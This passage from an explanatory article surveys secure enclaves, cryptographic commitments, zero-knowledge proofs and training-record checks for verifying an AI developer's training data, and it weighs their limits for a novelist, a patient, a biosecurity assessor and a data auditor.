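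The novelist and the developer would first agree on a short matching program to look for the novel. The enclave would prove that it was running that program, then receive the encrypted novel from the novelist and the encrypted training data from the developer. It would return "yes" or "no", with the source and date, and then erase everything. At a gigabyte per second, reading the invented developer's 48 terabytes would take about 13 hours, so it would make sense to check thousands of authors' books in one pass.

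*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial with a commercial model. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the benchmarking organisation MLCommons supplied secret questions from its safety test. The enclave ran the model on the questions without showing either side the other's secrets. The protection slows computing by less than 5 per cent. A trial in 2024 had used only an old model, GPT-2, and five rows of test data. The 2026 pilot involved no training data, but a search of such data could use much the same machinery.

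Enclaves replace trust in the developer with trust in the chip's manufacturer and the company that runs the computer, who could defeat the protection by working together. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators depended heavily on the chip makers. A bug in the enclave's software could also expose the data. The results reveal some information too, and a program that returned matching passages would reveal as much as an ordinary search.

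The more serious gap is that attestation covers the program but not the data. A developer could remove the pirated novels before sending its files to the enclave, and the program would correctly report that it had found none. Training the model inside the enclave would close the gap, but *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) considers this often impractical for large models with the most widely available enclaves, which don't extend to the graphics chips used for training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a compromise for fine-tuning, in which the developer trains outside the enclave and the enclave later recomputes selected parts of the training to check whether the results match.

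### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic commitment stops the developer from changing the data after somebody starts asking questions. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses a common form. Software computes a hash of each training example together with its source and licence, then hashes the hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one short code remains. The developer publishes that code. Readers can learn nothing useful about the documents from it, but the smallest edit to any of them would change it.

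The developer can show that a particular document is in the set by revealing the hashes that link it to the published code. For the invented developer's 10 billion documents, that takes 34 hashes, and the other documents stay hidden. But the novelist needs proof mainly when a developer denies using her book, and hashes can't show whether the denial is true if her edition differs even slightly from the developer's copy.

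A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else. Roughly, the developer turns a calculation into equations, commits to the secret numbers in them, and passes random checks that it would almost certainly fail if the equations didn't hold. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer first commits to its data and model and proves that training on the data produced the model. An auditor can later request any calculation on the data, such as a count of Maltese documents, and receive the result with a proof.

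Such proofs work for small models. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for decision trees, which are far simpler than language models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a modest image network. The OLMo training stage that Banaei and colleagues repeated had 23,852 steps. At 15 minutes per step, proving that stage would take about eight months, and each step of language-model training involves much more calculation than a step for the image network.

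Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by having the developer prove how the finished model behaves instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what score the model gets on it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The novelist could obtain a reliable measurement of how well the model predicts her chapter even though its weights are secret, but she would still have to interpret it by membership inference, which is prone to error.

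In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a substitute for a full proof that takes less computation. Their software keeps a signed record of each training step, with hashes of the data and a compact fingerprint of the model, and occasionally repeats a step to check it. The record can later be used to check whether a given item was in the data. Training a model of 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long with this software. The full set of checks requires open training data. If only the weights are public, outsiders can still check that test questions stayed out of training. The method allows neither for a model available only as an online service. It also depends on the developer being unable to tamper with a disguised program running on the developer's own computers.

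### Proving that nothing is missing

Proving that a list of training data is complete requires the developer to account for every training step, whereas proving that a book was included only requires someone to produce the copy and link it to the training. A commitment alone can't prove completeness, because the developer can commit to a tidy dataset and also train on other data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) states that its guarantees don't cover a developer that forges the committed dataset.

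*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes ways to catch a developer who misreports what a model was trained on. A checker receives the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. Because models memorise recent text best, the checker can test whether each saved copy had just trained on the documents the developer claims. These tests use about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the training. But they can't find undeclared documents, because the checker doesn't know what to test for.

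Repeating part of the training is a better check because extra data leads to different weights, but the checker has to pick the right part. One step in the OLMo stage used about 2.1 million tokens, enough for 16 novels, so a developer could hide 160 novels in ten steps. If the checker repeated 1 per cent of the steps at random, the chance of including at least one of those ten would be just under 10 per cent. A 95 per cent chance would require repeating about a quarter of the training. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations.

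A developer could also train on undeclared books first and present the resulting weights as the random starting point of the declared run. Choi and colleagues prevent this by computing the starting weights from a hash of the declared data, so the developer can't choose them. No similar method handles synthetic data. If one model learns from the novel and then writes the training text for another, the second model's data list can be complete without including any of the book's text.

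Membership tests don't solve this problem either. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) points out that failing to detect a dataset is not evidence that the developer didn't use it, and proposes a separate test that looks for positive signs of non-use. That test could help a developer answer an accusation about one named collection, but it can't rule out the use of others.

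### Who can use which technique

The novelist is the easiest to help. A search service suits her if she trusts the developer, and an enclave suits her if she would rather not send the developer her unpublished work. A commitment made on the day of release would make it harder for the developer to remove her book from the data before searching it. Membership inference gives her at most a reason to investigate, but a publisher with a few dozen similar novels, some unpublished, could learn more from it.

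The patient can use a search service or an enclave if the program accepts short texts. An enclave could also encrypt the stored copy of his post so that only he could open it. Membership inference threatens him more than it helps him. A proof that his post was in the data wouldn't show what else the developer had stored with it.

The biosecurity assessor gains most from enclaves. Trask and colleagues' design lets each side hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out. She could therefore run her hazardous documents through the developer's filter and learn how many it missed, without seeing the filter's rules or showing the developer her documents.

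The auditor can already get her count of Maltese documents from an enclave, and may one day be able to get it from a zero-knowledge proof. Membership tests and searches for known passages are of little use to her. With any of the four techniques, she would still need to read a sample to judge what kind of Maltese it is.
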